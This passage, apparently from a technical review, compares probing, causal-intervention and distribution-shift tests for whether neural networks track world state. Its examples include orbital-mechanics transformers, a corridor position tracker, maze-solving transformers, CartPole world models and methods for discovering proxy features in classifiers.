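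The short context also works only because the set-up is simpler than the original. Liu and colleagues mention that they used a single time interval where Vafa and colleagues used two. They also gave every star the same mass. In the original simulations, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, so two planets with the same last two positions could have accelerations that differed tenfold. To tell them apart, a network would need at least a third position, which shows how strongly the path has been bending.

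The larger gap in the reply is that it changes the test as well as the network. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks on a few force labels, as the original test did, so they haven't shown that the improved networks would pass where the first one failed. They also used linear probes but ran no interventions to check whether the networks use the information the probes found.

### Better forecasts without readable forces

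Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to fine-tuning with a transformer almost the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate and a long context. They trained it on only 100,000 orbits, then gave it 25 force labels per orbit and measured how closely its predicted forces matched the true direction. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the predicted forces point, on average, no more towards the true direction than away from it. The ordinary network scored 0.34 over eight planets and two time intervals.

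Describing each planet's position relative to its star raised the score only to 0.37. The score rose to 0.54 when the researchers also trained the network to make its activations for a planet change predictably as the planet moved. For Earth at the shorter interval, the three scores were 0.44, 0.56 and 0.86. This suggests the form of the input and the training objective both affect whether a network can learn forces from a few labels. But the researchers trained each network only once, and the results varied widely between orbits.

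Another of their results makes a low score harder to interpret. They trained some networks from the start to predict forces as well as positions. After the same fine-tuning, these networks scored 0.28, lower than the ordinary network. Either these networks had never learned forces well, or this kind of fine-tuning fails to reveal what a network has learned. The first explanation is quite possible, because the test stars were at least about a hundred times heavier than any star in the training data.

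Christou and colleagues also used a linear probe to read a planet's acceleration from the activations of four networks, without fine-tuning them. The probes' errors were 99% as large as those from always predicting zero. One network received extra information about how the bodies move relative to each other, and its forecasting error was less than a third of its counterpart's, but the planet's acceleration was no easier to read from its activations. This supports the original claim that good forecasts don't require readable forces. It can't show why the forces were unreadable, because these networks had both the fine bins and the long context that Liu and colleagues blame.

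### Is an ellipse a proxy?

When a single planet orbits a star of known mass without disturbance, its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel give the same information as its position and velocity, so either description can be calculated from the other. This is why each network in the table above also carried a good deal of information about the other set of quantities. The ellipse is therefore a way of describing the planet's state, and a network that uses it to make forecasts has a world representation for undisturbed orbits. The network doesn't need to represent force separately, because force can be calculated from the state.

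The two networks differ more in how much of the past they use. Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, completing an orbit every 6.3 time steps, and a passing object suddenly makes it 10% faster. It now follows an ellipse that reaches a distance of 1.53 from the star and takes 8.9 time steps to complete. Two positions recorded after the push are enough to determine the new ellipse. A curve fitted to the last 100 positions would still be close to the old circle, because nearly all of them come from before the push.

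A planet's current ellipse always determines where it goes next if nothing else disturbs it. An ellipse fitted to the planet's distant past is a proxy that matches the current one exactly until something disturbs the planet, which never happened in the training data. The window counter in the corridor failed because its window was too short, but here the longer window is fragile, because two consecutive positions already contain the whole state and older ones add nothing and may be out of date.

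Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying mechanism could handle radically new situations, but they did not test this. Pushing the planet in the middle of an orbit would be a good test, because the orbits before and after the push can both fall within the training range. The Keplerian network might fail, or it might succeed because it has learned to give recent positions more weight. An experimenter could then change the length of the ellipse represented in the network's activations. If the network uses the ellipse, its forecasts should follow the new curve.

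## What the tests show when applied together

A study of the disturbed planet would need all three kinds of test, because each answers a different question. Each can also mislead in its own way:

| | Probe | Causal intervention | Distribution-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can we read the state from the activations? | Does the output depend on what we changed? | Are the answers still right on different inputs? |
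| Needed beforehand | The activations and the true state | Activations we can change, and a prediction of what each edit should do | Right answers for the new inputs, and usually a guess at the proxy |
| Typical false positive | The probe reads a proxy or computes the state itself | The edit works by an abnormal route or changes a proxy | The proxy still works on the new inputs |
| Typical false negative | The state has a form the probe can't read | The edit is incomplete, or a second copy takes over | The network tracks the state but fails for another reason |
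| Main cost | Labelling the states | Finding what to edit, and running controls | Making or collecting the new data |

All three tests share one weakness, which is that none can expose a proxy that equals the state on every input tested.

### Diagnosing the corridor

Suppose an experimenter has a position tracker and a window counter but doesn't know which is which. Each network stores its result in one activation. The experimenter tests both on walks of up to ten moves and then on long random walks:

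| Test | Tracker, short walks | Counter, short walks | Tracker, long walks | Counter, long walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on walks of the same kind (R²) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe carried over from short walks (R²) | – | – | 1 | −2.4 |
| Right moves after the experimenter writes in a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps at which the network allows exactly the legal moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |

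On short walks, the tests do not distinguish the networks. On long walks, the carried-over probe does worse on the counter than always guessing the average position, because the count is on average two positions too low. Retraining the probe corrects this constant error and raises R² to 0.42. A probe given only the sum of the last ten moves, the kind of baseline Garg calls a floor, would also score 0.42, so the activation contains only this proxy and not a noisy record of the position.

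Writing in a position works even on long walks, so the experimenter has to copy activations from real runs to tell the networks apart. The two earlier walks share their last ten moves but end at 4 and 5. Copying the activation from one walk into the other changes only the tracker's output.

Probes and edits, like behavioural tests, therefore have to use data where the proxy and the state disagree. Testing more short walks would only make the experimenter more confident in a wrong answer. The shift test alone would show that the counter fails on long walks, but not whether it fails because it stores the wrong quantity or only because long walks differ from its training data.

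### A case where the tests agree

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied all three tests to language models they had trained to give the order of three or five objects after a series of rearrangements. Before testing, they worked out what probes and patches should show for each of several possible algorithms.

The models used one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. Others first computed parity, which is whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and these models then identified the final order among the rest by combining rearrangements in a similar way.

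Probes could read parity from early layers in the parity models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the others. For the patching test, the researchers changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original activations over longer and longer stretches of the sequence. In the middle layers of the parity models, restoring too short a stretch produced orderings with the wrong parity. The probing and patching tests always agreed on which group a model belonged to.

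The length test results also fitted this pattern. On sequences longer than those in training, the parity models still got parity right at some lengths where they had begun to get the full order wrong. The other models began to get both wrong at the same length and generally did better on long sequences. Parity follows from the rules at any length, so it isn't a proxy here. The parity models failed on the rest of the computation, which the researchers suspect relied on memorisation. Although the tests agreed, Li and colleagues describe the expected results as necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm.

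### Agents that succeed without accurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three designs of latent world model. These networks encode observations and predict the next code. The tasks came from a simulator that supplied the true state. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright, in CartPole it swings a pole upright by moving a cart, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-part arm to a target. Two of the designs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn partly from reward. The third, LeWM, learns only to predict codes, and a separate planner uses its predictions to choose actions.

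Their definition of faithful dynamics requires encoding and predicting to agree. They measured this agreement by latent rollout consistency (LRC):

1. Encode the start of a recorded episode.
2. Give the prediction rule the recorded actions for H steps, without any new observations.
3. Encode what really happened up to step H.
4. Compute the R² between the predicted and real codes over 1,000 episodes.

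A faithful model scores 100% for every H. These are results for CartPole, with the true state as input or with a single image plus the true velocities:

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
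| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward when its 30-step predictions were nearly worthless as when they were fairly good. Its controller may have learned what to do without needing long predictions. LeWM made good predictions but earned little reward from images. The researchers point out that swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so consistency at 30 steps may not be enough for planning.

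They conclude that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That seems too strong for LeWM with the true state, which scored 99.9% at 30 steps and solved CartPole.

Differences in training data also confound the comparison between designs. LeWM's training data included 1,000 episodes with actions from the same kind of random process that produced the test episodes, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts to earn reward. Some of their low scores could therefore reflect gaps in their training data, as in the taxi study. Measuring LRC on episodes that the agents produced themselves would help separate the effects of design and training data.

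### Why velocity is harder than position

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained nonlinear probes to read the true state from the codes. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were mostly 0–7%, and velocity errors were 3–22%. A single image shows the pole's position but not its velocity, so a network has to work out the velocity from several images. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one image at a time, their velocity errors rose to about 130%.

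Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with three images raised its LRC at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. For DreamerV3, the same addition lowered LRC from 63.8% to 37.9%, perhaps because the network received the velocities while encoding but not while predicting.

LeWM can also fail when its input includes the velocities. In another experiment, the researchers passed the true CartPole state through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible scrambling function, which preserved all the information. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. A network can therefore receive the whole state and still fail to learn its dynamics because of the form of the input.

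### Three faults, planted on purpose

The researchers also tested their measures on CartPole agents with known faults. These agents chose actions with a planner that used the simulator's own rules, and they contained no learned network. To create the faults, the researchers added increasing amounts of random error to either the predictions or the code.

| Planted fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Reward | LRC |
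|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code, noisy predictions | Stays perfect | Stays perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Scrambled code, noisy predictions | Poor even without noise | Stays perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy code, exact predictions | Stays high | Stays high | Can stay high | Collapses |

Probes can't detect noisy predictions, because they read the code before the network uses it to predict anything. In the agent with a scrambled code, the linear probe did badly even before the researchers added any noise, so its low score indicated only that the code was nonlinear. A noisy code didn't necessarily lower the reward, probably because the planner replanned from a new observation after every action, before small errors could grow.

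LRC responded to all three faults. But it can't replace probes, since a code that carries little information may be easy to predict. LRC also gives more weight to parts of the code that vary more, so if velocity accounted for little of the code's variance, predicting it badly would barely lower the score.

### Decodable, but without causal effect

Suppose a probe reads the state well, but editing the state changes nothing. This has several possible explanations:

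| Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|
| The network carries the state but doesn't use it | Edit every place where a probe finds it, all at once |
| The probe and the network use different directions | Search for directions by their effect on the output |
| The code has several parts, and the edit disturbs one of them | Split the activations into features and edit them separately |
| Later layers overwrite the edit, as may have happened in the counting vision transformer | Edit later layers and other tokens |
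| A second copy takes over | Find the copies and edit them together |

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied transformers that received a list of open connections between maze cells and had to write out the path from a start to a target. Earlier attempts to change the path by editing directions found with probes had failed. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They found that one network, which they call Stan, represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. They think the earlier edits failed because editing along a probe's direction also disturbed the shared feature.

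In their study of the truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues removed 54 features that ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for effect on the model's answers. This flipped 27% of answers. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing such features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for equally many features aligned only with the probe, a much smaller difference than without the split.

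In their results, the number of flipped answers rose until about 96 of these shared features were removed, then fell because the additional features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Editing many features at once may therefore seem to do nothing because the effects cancel out.

### Used, but failing under a shift

In another common case, edits show that the network uses a variable, but its answers go wrong on new inputs. The variable may be a proxy. Alternatively, it may be the state, and the network either computes it wrongly on those inputs or makes poor use of a correct value. The experimenter can narrow this down in three steps:

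1. Retrain the probe on the new inputs. If it reads the state correctly, look for the fault in later layers.
2. If it doesn't, write the correct state into the activations. If the answers recover, the fault lies in how the network computed the state.
3. Compare inputs that share the suspected proxy but differ in state. If the stored value is the same for both, the network is tracking the proxy.

Stan failed on mazes with more connections than its training mazes, which also made the input longer. When Spies and colleagues added a connection inside the network, without lengthening the input, in 35% of cases Stan behaved as if the connection existed. So part of the problem lay in processing the longer input rather than in using a representation with more connections, though 35% is far from reliable.

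A shift in the inputs can also spoil an intervention, as happened with Stan. To test whether an edit could remove a connection, the experiment needed inputs with one extra connection, and Stan couldn't handle those inputs even before the edit. Every attempt at removal failed, but because of this problem, we can't tell from the failures whether removal works.

In Garg's statistical task, the transformers had to combine the results of several studies without information on how much the true effects varied between studies. On familiar data, their errors were within 3% of those of an ideal method that had this information. After the shift, they were 2.1 to 2.6 times as large, even though probes recovered about the same share of the available information as before. This points to a fault in the later layers, which may have used that information badly. But the data also contained less information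 about the variation after the shift, so a network couldn't be expected to match the ideal method.

### Robust, but with no readable state

A network can also pass every shift test even though no probe can find the state. The tests may have been too mild, or the network may store the state in a form the probes cannot read.

Transformers can also store the effects of moves instead of states. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can track any finite world by combining the effects of longer and longer stretches of moves. In a five-position version of their gridworld, where moving into a wall has no effect, two moves left take positions 1, 2 and 3 to 1, position 4 to 2, and position 5 to 3. A layer that stores this rule represents what the two moves do from any starting position, but not where the walker is. Researchers can test for this by training probes to read the effects of stretches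 and checking whether the state appears in later layers.

The network may also not need to represent the whole state yet. A transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so in the corridor it could give the right next moves without distinguishing positions 2, 3 and 4 in its activations, and compute the difference later if it matters. Training the network briefly on a task that requires telling these positions apart would show how easily it can do so, but not whether its activations distinguished them before that training.

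A probe trained on one kind of data and tested on another may fail even if the model still represents the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that read from a language model's activations whether its answer is correct. These probes did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of data, but linear probes trained and tested on the same kind could still do well. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

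### When nobody knows the proxy

Most of these tests start from a suspected proxy. An experimenter who knows the true state could look for one in the failures, by collecting pairs of histories that lead to the same state but get different predictions and checking what the pairs have in common. In the corridor, the window counter is wrong exactly when the walker was not at 1 ten moves earlier, which would be a strong clue that the network forgets older moves.

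Photographs and text rarely come with such a complete description of the state. One approach relies on proxies being easy to learn. *Bias in the Shadows* lists methods that train a second network to detect examples with a proxy, or that group examples by how a network treats them early in training. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attached a small network to an intermediate layer and trained it to predict the label from the features available there. They then adjusted the earlier layers until the small network could no longer tell the labels apart, and repeated the two steps. On the images that join a digit to a photograph, this suppressed the digit and made the photograph easier to decode.

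Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature may be the right one, so they use the error on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) to decide how much to suppress it. But if the feature is only a proxy and also works on the validation data, that error gives little reason to suppress it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method for image networks that researchers can't retrain. The method splits the network's activations into concepts, uses gradients to identify the suspicious ones, and tests the effect of suppressing them.

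Researchers can search for proxies more explicitly in text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model training examples without their labels and had it propose possible proxies as short programs, such as a check for the word "never". They kept the candidates that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove each cue without changing the right answer, and measured how the classifier's prediction changed.

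Researchers applied these tests together to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten cues passed the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One cue was associated with about tenfold higher odds of the label, but neither classifier relied on it. A correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on a cue.

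Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of online comments for proxies for toxicity. Their method found terms for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered cues raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as with hand-labelled groups (70.1%).

The method misses proxies that a short program can't express, such as topic or style. Removing a cue may also change other things in the text, so the measured effect could be too large. In one dataset recording which of two answers people prefer, none of 95 candidate cues passed the statistical checks. That could mean that the data contained no simple proxy, or that it contained one the search couldn't express.
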